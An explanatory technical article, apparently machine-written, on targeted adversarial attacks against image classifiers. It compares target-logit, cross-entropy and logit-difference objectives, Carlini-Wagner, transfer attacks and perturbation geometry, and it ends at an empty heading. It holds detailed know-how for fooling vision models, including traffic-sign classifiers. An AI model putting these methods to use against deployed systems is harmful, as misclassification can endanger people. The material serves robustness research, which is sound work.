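# Why attacks that raise only the target logit work on one-hot classifiers and lose ground when all outputs must move

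## Classifier outputs, output codes and measures of an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported such inputs for neural networks that classify images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer, such as making the network classify an 80 km/h sign as a 30 km/h sign. How much of the image the attacker has to change depends partly on how the network's outputs encode its answer. Many attacks concentrate on the target class's output, which requires close to the smallest possible change on the most common kind of classifier but works poorly on several other kinds.

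Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, tested two attacks on a classifier of German traffic signs that had one output for each type of sign and picked the largest. The older attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, works on two outputs at a time, the target's and its strongest rival's. The newer attack, JMA, sets conditions on all the outputs and solves for the smallest change to the image that meets them together, at least approximately. JMA succeeded more often, which seems odd because the two outputs used by the older attack should be nearly all that matters on such a classifier. JMA also changed the images more, although it was designed to find the smallest change.

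### Three ways to read an output vector

An image classifier takes in pixel values, which here lie between 0 and 1, and computes a much shorter list of numbers called logits, written z. A final activation function turns the logits into scores within a fixed range, and a decoding rule turns the scores into an answer. Classifiers with the same underlying layers can differ in these last two steps. Suppose a network with four outputs produces the logits (2.0, −0.5, 1.0, −1.5) for some image.

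A one-hot classifier has one output per class. The name comes from the label vectors, which hold a 1 in the place of the correct class and a 0 everywhere else. The usual activation is the softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The four scores are 0.676, 0.055, 0.249 and 0.020. They are positive and add up to one, so people read them as probabilities. The classifier predicts class 1, which has the highest score. The softmax never changes the order of the logits, so the largest logit is enough to identify the predicted class.

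Error-correcting output codes (ECOC) spread each class over all the outputs. The designer gives every class a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s as long as the output vector, and trains the network to reproduce the codeword of the correct class. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, proposed this as a protection against adversarial examples, since an attacker would have to disturb several outputs at once. Their decoding has two steps. The tanh function first squeezes each logit into the range from −1 to 1, which turns the example into (0.96, −0.46, 0.76, −0.91), and the classifier takes the inner product of these scores with every codeword. That inner product is the correlation. The classifier then replaces negative correlations with zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the results again look like probabilities.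 With four classes and four codewords:

| Class | Codeword | Correlation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | + + + + | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| B | + − + − | 3.09 | 0.75 |
| C | + + − − | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| D | + − − + | −0.24 | 0 |

The answer is B, whose signs match those of the outputs in every place. These codewords are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, in which any two rows differ in exactly half their places. That is two places here and sixteen in the 32-place code that researchers have used for traffic signs. The rows are also orthogonal, so an output that equals one codeword exactly has zero correlation with all the others, and the network gives that codeword's class a probability of 1. Verma and Swami point out that one-hot encoding is a special case of this scheme, with the rows of the identity matrix as codewords and softmax in place of tanh.

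Each output of a multi-label classifier separately indicates whether one label applies, for example whether an image contains a car, a person or a dog. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), maps the four logits to scores of 0.88, 0.38, 0.73 and 0.18, and the classifier reports every label whose score exceeds 0.5. A score exceeds 0.5 exactly when its logit is positive, so here labels 1 and 3 are present and labels 2 and 4 are absent. With n labels there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, or about a million for 20 labels.

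The same change to a logit can therefore alter the output under one decision rule but not another. If the third logit rises from 1.0 to 2.1 and the others stay fixed, the one-hot classifier switches from class 1 to class 3. The ECOC classifier stays with B, whose correlation rises to 3.30, and the multi-label classifier outputs the same two labels. If the third logit instead falls from 1.0 to −0.2, the one-hot classifier stays with class 1, but the multi-label classifier drops label 3. The ECOC classifier still outputs B, whose correlation is 2.13 against 1.60 for C, although one of the four signs is now wrong.

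### The smallest change that gives the target

Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted attack as an optimisation problem, and later work still measures itself against it. Write x for the original image, δ for the change that the attacker adds to it, f for the network, φ for the decoding rule and t for the answer that the attacker wants. The problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to φ(f(x + δ)) = t and every value of x + δ lying in [0, 1].

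Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The last condition ensures that the changed image is still valid. The target t is a single class for a one-hot or ECOC classifier. For a multi-label classifier, t specifies whether each label is present or absent.

The images that receive the answer t form a region in the space of all images, and the attacker wants the point in that region nearest to x. Finding this point exactly is hard because the classifier is highly nonlinear and the condition on its answer is all or nothing, so an image that narrowly misses the target fails just as one far away does. Practical attacks solve an easier problem instead, and they differ largely in which problem they choose.

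The attacks here assume white-box access, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Carlini and Wagner regard the white-box assumption as both cautious and realistic, because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it and use the result against the original model.

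An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. It is easier than a targeted attack, since an attacker could always run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report three cases: a target drawn at random from the wrong classes, the easiest target for each image and the hardest. Tondi and colleagues draw each target at random from the wrong classes, and most of their tests use 200 images that the network classified correctly.

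White-box access gives the attacker the Jacobian, written J. This matrix has a row for every output and a column for every input value, and the entry in row i and column j is ∂f_i/∂x_j, the rate at which output i changes as input value j changes. Each row is thus the gradient of one output. For a small change δ, the Jacobian predicts all the outputs at once:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

This is the first-order approximation. The function f can stand for the logits or for the output scores; JMA's experiments use the logits.

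A toy case with two pixels and two outputs shows why the whole matrix matters. Let the rows of J be (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The change δ = (0.10, 0.05) raises the first output by 2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.25, but it also changes the second by −0.10 + 0.05 = −0.05. To raise the first output by 0.25 without changing the second, the attacker needs roughly δ = (0.083, 0.083), whose length is 0.118 instead of 0.112. The increase in length is small here because the two rows point in quite different directions.

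Verma and Swami use the same approximation to link the image and logit spaces. The logits move by at most ‖J‖ times the length of δ, where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. If a decoding rule forces the attacker to move the logits further, and ‖J‖ stays about the same, the smallest possible change to the image also grows. The approximation is accurate only near x, so JMA recomputes the Jacobian whenever its first step fails to reach the target.

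### Measuring success and distortion

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images for which the classifier outputs exactly what the attacker chose. For a multi-label classifier, every label must match the attacker's target, so an attack that sets 19 of 20 labels correctly has failed. The rate also depends on how much effort the attack is allowed. Tondi and colleagues, for instance, counted an attack as failed if it had produced no adversarial image within an hour.

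They also report a label success rate (bASR), which gives credit for near misses. They describe it as the average percentage of labels that the attack successfully modifies, but their numbers fit the share of labels that end with the wanted value, including those that had it from the start. SemA-ML, one of the attacks they tested, never reached the full target when 5 or 10 of the 20 labels had to flip, yet its bASR was 0.74 with 5 labels and 0.50 with 10. Leaving the images untouched would have scored 0.75 and 0.50, so a bASR means little unless the reader knows how many labels had to change.

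For distortion, the usual measure here is the mean square error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all the input values. On pixel values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.013, or a little over three steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. Older papers often give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels instead. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, define it for pixel values up to 255, and on the 0-to-1 scale their definition becomes

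PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

The same MSE of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ is then about 38 dB. Because of the minus sign, a higher PSNR means a smaller change. An increase of 10 dB cuts the MSE to a tenth, and an increase of 3 dB cuts it to about half. Neither MSE nor PSNR measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance of this kind captures human perception perfectly.

The MSE formula in the JMA paper is wrong. It divides ‖δ‖₂ by the square root of the number of input values, which gives the root mean square, but the reported values are mean squares. The journal version of *JMA* (2025) prints the same formula. Tondi and colleagues posted a first version in January 2024, with distortions in PSNR, and a revision in August 2025, with the same results in MSE. For one Carlini-Wagner setting against an ECOC classifier of small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), the two figures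 are 37.87 dB and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which agree if the second is a mean square. If it were a root mean square, it would correspond to about 76 dB.

There is a trade-off between an attack's success and its distortion, so Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat an attack as a problem with two objectives. Even a single attack's results can vary widely with its settings. When Zhang and colleagues gave the Carlini-Wagner attack more search steps and iterations against their own ECOC classifier for CIFAR-10, its success rate rose from 53.6% to 92.6%. The PSNR fell from 39.71 to 36.97 dB, so the MSE nearly doubled.

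A paper can average distortion only over the images on which the attack succeeded, so the averages for two attacks may cover different images. Suppose that one attack succeeds on the easier half of the images, with an MSE of 1 × 10⁻⁴ on each. A second attack has the same MSE on those images and also succeeds on the harder half, with an MSE of 5 × 10⁻⁴ on each. Its average is 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times that of the first attack, although it did no worse on any image. Tondi and colleagues raise this point about one of their multi-label tests, where JMA succeeded on 88% of the images and a multi-label form of Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 72% with a lower average MSE. The additional 16% probably needed stronger changes. But a higher average could equally mean that an attack changes images more than necessary, and one success rate and one average per attack are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

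Curves of success rate against distortion can give a better comparison of two attacks. For each distortion budget ε, a curve shows the share of images on which an attack succeeds with a change no larger than ε. An image on which the attack fails counts as a failure at every budget, so the curves compare both attacks on the same images. Zhang and colleagues plot success against PSNR in this way for their ECOC classifiers. Cinà and colleagues also record, for each image, the smallest successful change found by any of the more than 100 attack implementations in their benchmark. They then score each attack by how close its whole curve comes to the curve built from these smallest changes, and they cap the number of forward and backward passes each attack may use. For the traffic-sign test, Tondi and colleagues give a success rate and an average distortion for each setting, but no curve.

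## What attacks on one-hot classifiers optimise

Attacks that use gradient descent replace the all-or-nothing condition on the classifier's answer with an objective, a smoother quantity that falls as the image approaches the target class.

Papers often describe different objectives as "raising the target". A target-only attack uses an objective containing only the target's logit z_t or its score p_t. Raising z_t differs from raising p_t because the softmax makes p_t depend on every logit. A cross-entropy attack minimises −log p_t, which is the loss used to train most classifiers, with the target in place of the correct class. A difference attack reduces z_r − z_t, where r is the non-target class that currently has the largest logit.

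### How the rivals enter the cross-entropy gradient

Writing out the softmax turns the cross-entropy loss into

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The gradient of the first term with respect to the image is −∇z_t. The gradient of the second is Σ_i exp(z_i) ∇z_i divided by Σ_j exp(z_j), which is an average of all the logit gradients weighted by the softmax scores. Together they give

∇L = Σ_i p_i ∇z_i − ∇z_t

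Since the scores add up to one, this equals

∇L = Σ_{i≠t} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_t)

Cross-entropy compares the target with every other class and weights each comparison by the other class's score. In the earlier example, the scores are 0.676, 0.055, 0.249 and 0.020. If class 3 is the target, a descent step raises z_3 relative to z_1 with weight 0.676, z_2 with weight 0.055 and z_4 with weight 0.020, so the step mostly raises z_3 relative to z_1.

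*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) follows this gradient over the course of an attack. At the start, the true class r usually has a probability p_r close to 1, so the gradient is approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t and cross-entropy starts out as a difference attack. Once no class has a score above 0.9, several rival classes contribute to the gradient. As the target's probability approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero.

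The gradient fades because the weights on the rivals add up to 1 − p_t. With a single rival, 1 − p_t equals 1/(1 + exp(z_t − z_r)), which is about 0.0025 when the target logit leads by 6 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when it leads by 20. Multiplying the gradient by a large constant helps only until the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

An untargeted attack has the same problem at the start. It usually maximises the cross-entropy of the true class, whose gradient is tiny while the network is confident and correct. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that this made ordinary networks look more robust than they were. When an attack failed on an image, they reran it with the second most likely class as the target. For one small CIFAR-10 network, this reduced accuracy under a multi-step attack from 6.26% to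 0.10%, even though the original attack had as many random starts.

The score p_t has a worse gradient than its logarithm. By the chain rule, ∇p_t = −p_t ∇L. Raising p_t moves the image in the same direction as lowering the cross-entropy, but the factor p_t makes the gradient vanish at the start of the attack, when p_t is near 0, as well as at the end, when p_t is near 1. The small initial gradient matters whenever an attack has to balance its objective against something else, such as the size of the change.

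### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition that the classifier must output t with a penalty. Their attacks minimise

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where D measures the distance between the images, f is meant to be zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs t, and the constant c sets how much f counts against distance. They compared seven choices of f on 1,000 images, and report the results for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each image they tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser at each value.

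The table gives the formulas as originally printed, where p_r is the highest score among the other classes and (e)⁺ is the larger of e and zero. The function softplus(e) is log(1 + exp(e)), a smooth version of (e)⁺. Distances are Euclidean, and each average covers only successful attacks.

| Objective | What it uses | Distance, random target | Success | Distance, hardest target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
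| f1 = −L + 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f2 = (p_r − p_t)⁺ | Score difference | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f3 = softplus(p_r − p_t) − log 2 | Score difference | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| f4 = (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | Target score | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| f5 = −log(2p_t − 2) | Target score | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| f6 = (z_r − z_t)⁺ | Logit difference | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
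| f7 = softplus(z_r − z_t) − log 2 | Logit difference | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The averages for f2 and f3 are misleadingly low because they exclude failed attacks, which were more than half of the attempts. Of the four objectives that always succeeded, f6 needed the smallest changes, though f7 and f5 were within about 3% of it for random targets.

The scores do badly because the softmax flattens them. Carlini and Wagner found that z_t rises almost in a straight line between an original image and its adversarial version, so p_t follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. Suppose p_t is one in a million on the original image. The gradient of f4 then carries a factor of about 10⁻⁶, and c has to be around a million before the image moves. By the time p_t approaches one half, the factor has grown to about 0.25, and with the same c the distance term has almost no effect. The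 average c for f4 was about 10⁶. The score differences f2 and f3 have the same flaw, since p_r and p_t both barely change while the network is confident. Logits have no such flat region, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

Two of the printed formulas cannot be right. Minimising f1 would raise the cross-entropy and push the image away from the target. In f5, the quantity 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined. Reversing the sign of the loss repairs f1, and the simplest repair of f5 is −log(2p_t), which reaches zero when p_t is one half. This equals the cross-entropy minus log 2, and a constant has no effect on the search, so the two repaired objectives should have produced the same distances. The table has 4.35 for one and 3.58 for the other. Another possible repair of f5, log(2 − 2p_t), would have a tiny gradient at the start, like f4, which is hard to reconcile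 with f5's 100% success.

The row for f5 is probably closer to how cross-entropy behaves. The softplus in f7 is exactly the cross-entropy of a classifier with only two classes, the target and its strongest rival. When those two hold most of the probability, f7 and full cross-entropy should behave alike, and f5's 3.58 is close to f7's 3.53. Carlini and Wagner also report that the gradient of f1 averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. That pattern fits the score p_t, whereas the gradient of −log p_t is largest at the start, as derived above. Their conclusion that cross-entropy was the worst of the seven objectives is therefore doubtful, but the comparison between logit differences and score differences does not depend on either misprint.

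Their final attack uses a modified f6:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_r − z_t, −κ)

The parameter κ (kappa) is the margin by which the attacker wants the target logit to exceed the largest other logit. With κ = 0, the usual setting for small changes, the second term becomes constant once the two logits are equal. Only the distance term then has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles near the boundary between the two classes. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue into the target's region.

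Several other parts of the attack affect its results. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel of the changed image as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. They search for the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. In their test of f6 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values changed the image more. They also suggest several random starting points, because gradient descent can get stuck. Finally, they round the result to whole pixel levels and repair any damage from the rounding. A run with few search steps or a poor range for c can therefore miss a small change that the objective would allow.

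### Comparing objectives when every step has the same size

If the main problem with cross-entropy is the length of its gradient, it should do better when every step has the same size. Ozbulak and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, rescaling every step so that the absolute changes to the pixels had the same sum. Cross-entropy then needed 55 steps on average to reach the target, compared with 80 for the target's logit alone, 95 for a difference of two logits, and 116 for the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, which changes every pixel by the same amount.

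Cross-entropy also produced the smallest total change in Euclidean distance. The difference attack took more steps than the target-logit attack but ended with a smaller change, so the number of steps is a poor guide to distortion. Step counts varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 28 to 52. Ozbulak and colleagues also weighted the two gradients in the difference attack to produce a lead of 20, whereas Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero, so the Ozbulak result for the difference attack may not carry over to the original attack, which searches over c.

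Without the rescaling, the sign method became the fastest, taking 80 steps compared with 114 for cross-entropy, 126 for the difference and 134 for the target logit. It was fastest only because each of its steps changed the image much more.

The scale of a network's logits also affects the attack. Doubling all the logits leaves the predicted class unchanged but makes the softmax more confident, so the cross-entropy gradient fades sooner. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) compared objectives in untargeted attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to resist attack. On one network with unusually large logits, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 19.12%, while the logit-difference attack reduced it to 0.10%. On the other 18 networks the gap was at most about 6 percentage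 points, and cross-entropy was slightly better on four of them.

The scale of the logits can also weaken an attack on the logit difference. Another network in the same test had logits close to zero, and the difference attack left it with an accuracy of 47.78%. An objective that divides the difference by another gap between logits, which cancels out the scale, left an accuracy of 21.33%. Schwinn and colleagues' objective, which rescales the logits and adds random noise to them, left 7.54%.

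### Raising the target logit to fool an unseen model

The best evidence for raising z_t alone comes from transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an image on one network, the surrogate, and uses it against another that they cannot inspect. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) minimised only −z_t. The derivative of this loss with respect to z_t is always −1, while that of cross-entropy is p_t − 1, which shrinks to zero as the attack succeeds.

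The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and let each pixel value change by up to 16 on a 0–255 scale. Every attack also used momentum, smoothed gradients and random image resizing, which are standard ways to improve transfer between networks. When images were attacked for 300 steps on ResNet-50 and then tested on DenseNet-121, the logit loss produced the target class for 72.5% of them, against 42.6% for cross-entropy. On VGG-16, the figures were 62.7% and 30.4%. After 20 steps, the two losses were nearly level on DenseNet-121, at 29.3% and 26.9%. Most earlier work had stopped at about 20 steps, which helps to explain why the advantage had gone unnoticed. On Google's commercial image-recognition service, the logit loss got the target label into the results for 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy.

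The size of the advantage depends on the test. With a group of surrogate networks similar to the one under attack, both losses reached about 88%. When the target was the class the network already ranked second, Zhao and colleagues got 89.9% with cross-entropy and 83.8% with the logit loss. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) repeated this test in *Logit Margin Matters* but did not reproduce cross-entropy's lead on these easy targets, getting 77.4% with cross-entropy and 83.7% with the logit loss.

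Weng and colleagues trace the weakness of cross-entropy to the gap between the target's logit and the others. On ResNet-50, the gap grew quickly for a few steps and then stopped growing, and further steps lowered all the leading logits together. Their simplest remedy is to divide every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly, so the gradient takes longer to vanish. The table shows how often the attack reached the chosen class on the second network after 300 steps.

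| Objective | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 67.7% | 27.0% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 39.4% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 77.0% | 41.5% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 40.1% | 13.8% |
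| Logit loss | 71.8% | 37.8% | 13.9% |

Temperature also connects the three kinds of objective. Multiplying the loss by T, which leaves its minimum where it was, gives

−z_t + T · log Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

As T approaches zero, the second term approaches the largest logit, and the expression becomes Carlini and Wagner's f6. At T = 1 it is ordinary cross-entropy. As T grows, the second term approaches the average of all the logits plus a constant, so the attack raises the target relative to the average class. Weng and colleagues argue that the gradient of this average is close to zero in practice, which leaves only −z_t. Their results are consistent with this. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a temperature of 100 gave 72.3%, almost the same as the logit loss.

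In the four-output example, the true class has 98% of the softmax weight at T = 0.25, 68% at T = 1 and 30% at T = 10. As the temperature rises, the attack shifts from concentrating on the strongest rival to weighting all the rivals almost equally.

The best temperature for transfer need not be the best for small changes. An attacker who can inspect the network and wants the smallest change should stop as soon as the target leads, because raising z_t further adds distortion without any benefit. An objective that goes flat at the boundary suits this attacker. A transfer attacker does not know where the unseen network's boundary lies, and an image that barely succeeds on the surrogate will often fail elsewhere. Since the allowance for each pixel is fixed, it makes sense to use it to build a larger lead. All the attacks in these transfer tests had the same allowance, so their success rates are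 little evidence of which objective needs the smallest change.

Researchers disagree about how much the other classes matter for transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that the logit loss beat the Carlini-Wagner objective at every κ they tried. They suggest that lowering the other logits is unnecessary and may interfere with raising the target logit. Weng and colleagues maintain that a wider gap between the target logit and the others helps. Their results support this when the surrogate is ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121, where a temperature of 5 or 10 beat the logit loss. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, the logit loss was at least as good as any temperature up to 20.

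*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) reduces the need to choose a temperature for each surrogate by normalising the logits, and reports higher success than the logit loss. The choice of loss is only part of the explanation. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), fine-tuning the finished adversarial images raised the success of cross-entropy from 11.3% to 50.3% for transfer between DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The logit loss gained less from fine-tuning, since weaker attacks had more room to improve.

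### When the strongest rival is the wrong one to follow

A difference attack compares the true class with only one rival class at a time, so an untargeted attack can move the input in the wrong direction. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) shows this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. The true class is 0, and the attacker may move the input by up to ε in either direction. Moving it left eventually gives class 2 the highest logit. Moving it right narrows the gap between classes 0 and 1, but class 1's logit never exceeds class 0's within the allowed range.

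An attack that maximises max(z_1, z_2) − z_0 targets whichever of classes 1 and 2 has the larger logit at its starting point. If it starts in the right half of the range, it targets class 1, reaches the edge and fails, but from the left half it targets class 2 and succeeds. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, and in a more extreme version of the example only 25%. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted runs a separate attack on each difference, here z_1 − z_0 and z_2 − z_0, and always succeeds in both versions.

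Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best attack on any linear classifier if the set of allowed changes is convex and the attack runs at least once for each wrong class. This works because a single linear function has no false peaks, whereas the maximum of several can have more than one peak. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, the ordinary attack with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the cases where success was possible. The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, and they construct examples in which the ordinary attack does better.

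Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, found a related failure in untargeted attacks that only lower the true class's score. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, the attack cut the true class to 30.25%, but the classifier was still correct because the rest of the probability was spread over nine other classes, the largest with only 20.24%. In another, the true class kept 34.74% but lost to a class with 57.45%, so the attack succeeded even though its cross-entropy loss was lower than in the first example.

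Their method, SDM, first lowers the true class's score. Later stages raise the strongest wrong class relative to the true class while pushing down the second-ranked class, then the third and so on, which frees probability for the strongest wrong class. Across five defended versions of one network, two datasets and two distance limits, SDM caused error rates that averaged 3.77 percentage points higher than a Carlini-Wagner attack did and 1.57 higher than the strongest single competitor did. The margin was sometimes small, as with one common defence on CIFAR-10, where SDM reached 53.30% and that competitor 52.86%. Liu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

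A targeted attack has to lower the gap between the target logit and every rival, so it minimises the largest of these gaps. On a linear classifier this function is convex, so the attack can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, which is the problem MultiTargeted describes for untargeted attacks. But it can still waste steps when lowering one gap raises another.

Suppose that two rivals lead the target by 1.0 and 0.9, and that a change (δ₁, δ₂) to two pixels lowers these leads by 2δ₁ − δ₂ and 2δ₂ − δ₁ respectively. A step of (0.2, −0.1) against the first rival cuts its lead to 0.5 but raises the second rival's lead to 1.3. A step of (−0.1, 0.2) against the second rival then brings the leads to 0.9 and 0.8. The total change is (0.1, 0.1), which a single step could have made with about a third of the movement. In this linear case, the extra movement takes time but doesn't add to the final distortion.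 But if the number of steps is limited, the attack may stop before it reaches the target.

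## How close raising one logit comes to the smallest possible change

A target-only attack ignores the other logits, and the extra distortion this causes depends on the directions of the logits' gradients. The geometry is simplest in a linear model, where the first-order approximation is exact because the gradients are the same everywhere. The distortion ratios below are calculated from that model without limits on pixel values, not measured. An attack counts as successful once the target logit equals the largest of the others.

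### One rival

Suppose that only class y has a higher logit than the target t, and write g = z_y − z_t for the gap between them. A change δ reduces the gap by (∇z_t − ∇z_y)·δ, so the attacker needs

(∇z_t − ∇z_y)·δ = g

Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along ∇z_t − ∇z_y reduces the gap most. The smallest successful change is therefore

δ* = g (∇z_t − ∇z_y) / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖²

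and its length is g / ‖∇z_t − ∇z_y‖. In geometric terms, the boundary between the two classes is flat, and δ* runs from the image to the boundary at a right angle.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) repeats this step on real networks. Because the boundary in these networks is curved, DeepFool recomputes the gradients after each step and continues until the predicted class changes. The attack is untargeted, so it moves toward whichever class's boundary appears nearest.

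How far the attacker has to go depends on more than the gap. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from attacked images as a defence. In the adversarially trained networks, the gap between the two largest logits was often near zero and rarely above 5, while the ordinary networks had much larger gaps. Yet attacks cut the ordinary networks' accuracy to 0% and left the adversarially trained networks at 41.5%. By the formula, adversarial training must have shrunk the differences between gradients even more than it shrank the gaps.

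A target-only attack moves along ∇z_t instead of ∇z_t − ∇z_y. If the angle between these two directions is θ, it has to travel 1/cos θ times as far. When ∇z_t and ∇z_y have the same length a, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them, the two lengths are

target-only: g / (a(1 − ρ))

optimum: g / (a√(2(1 − ρ)))

and their ratio is √(2/(1 − ρ)). Since MSE depends on the square of the length, its ratio is 2/(1 − ρ).

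| Cosine ρ | Length, target-only ÷ optimum | MSE, target-only ÷ optimum |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 20 |

When ρ is 0, each logit can change without affecting the other. The best attack raises the target by g/2 and lowers the rival by g/2, while the target-only attack raises the target by g. The two half-size changes make a smaller total change because each is squared before they are added.

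When ρ is positive, raising the target's logit also raises the rival's. At ρ = 0.9, raising the target's logit by 1 raises the rival's by 0.9, so the gap closes by only 0.1. Gradients of unequal length can make this worse. If the rival's gradient is twice as long as the target's and ρ is 0.5, both logits rise at the same rate and the target-only attack never succeeds. A difference attack still succeeds, with a change of length g/(1.73a).

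Raising only the target logit is therefore a poor strategy when the two classes' gradients align, which may happen when the classes look alike. For example, two speed-limit signs share a red ring and a white background, so a change that makes an image look more like one of them could raise both logits. How closely the gradients align has to be measured for each network.

### Several rivals

Extra rivals bring the target-only attack closer to the optimum. Suppose that m rivals all lead the target by g, and that all the gradients are orthogonal and of length a. The best attack raises the target by mg/(m + 1) and lowers each rival by g/(m + 1), so its length is

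(g/a) · √(m/(m + 1))

The target-only attack still has length g/a, so it is √(1 + 1/m) times as long as the smallest possible change. This ratio is 1.41 with one rival, 1.22 with two and 1.05 with nine. It falls because raising the target logit helps against every rival at once, while each rival logit has to be lowered separately.

Real images rarely have tied rivals. Suppose the true class has a logit of 6, a rival has 5 and the target has 0, and the gradients are orthogonal and of length 1. The attacker can then set each logit separately, and the length of the change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the logits.

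| Attack | True class | Rival | Target | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Target-only | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| One step against the true class | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.24 (fails) |
| A second step, against the rival | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5.10 |
| Optimum | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4.55 |

The target-only change is 32% longer than the smallest possible change, and its MSE is 74% higher. The two separate steps succeed but lower the true class further than necessary. The distance penalty in a Carlini-Wagner attack can correct this excess.

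With orthogonal gradients of length 1, the optimum always brings the target and its leading rivals to a common level L, where

L − z_t = Σ_i max(z_i − L, 0)

The sum runs over all the other classes, so the target logit rises by as much as the rival logits fall in total. In the example, 3.67 = 2.33 + 1.33, apart from rounding. A fourth class with a logit of 3 would make no difference because it is already below L.

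If all the gradients are orthogonal and equally long, a target-only change is at most 41% longer than the smallest possible change, and its MSE is at most double, however many classes there are. This is because the length of the target-only change depends only on the highest logit, and adding rival classes can only lengthen the smallest possible change.

Having many rivals is less help when the gradients align. If every pair of gradients has the same cosine ρ, the ratio for m tied rivals is

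√((1 + 1/m) / (1 − ρ))

With many rivals, this is close to 1.41 at ρ = 0.5 and 3.16 at ρ = 0.9. The excess comes from the part of the gradient that all the classes share, which raises every logit together and leaves the answer unchanged. Subtracting the average of all the logit gradients removes the shared part, and cross-entropy at a very high temperature performs this subtraction.

Weng and colleagues argued that this average is close to zero on real networks. If it is exactly zero, and the gradients have equal lengths and equal cosines, the target-only attack is optimal when all the rivals are tied. With ten classes and only one rival ahead of the target, it would still be 34% longer than the smallest possible change. Individual pairs of classes can also have closely aligned gradients even when the average is near zero, so a near-zero average does not rule out cases where the target-only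 attack is much longer than necessary.

### Exact minima on small networks

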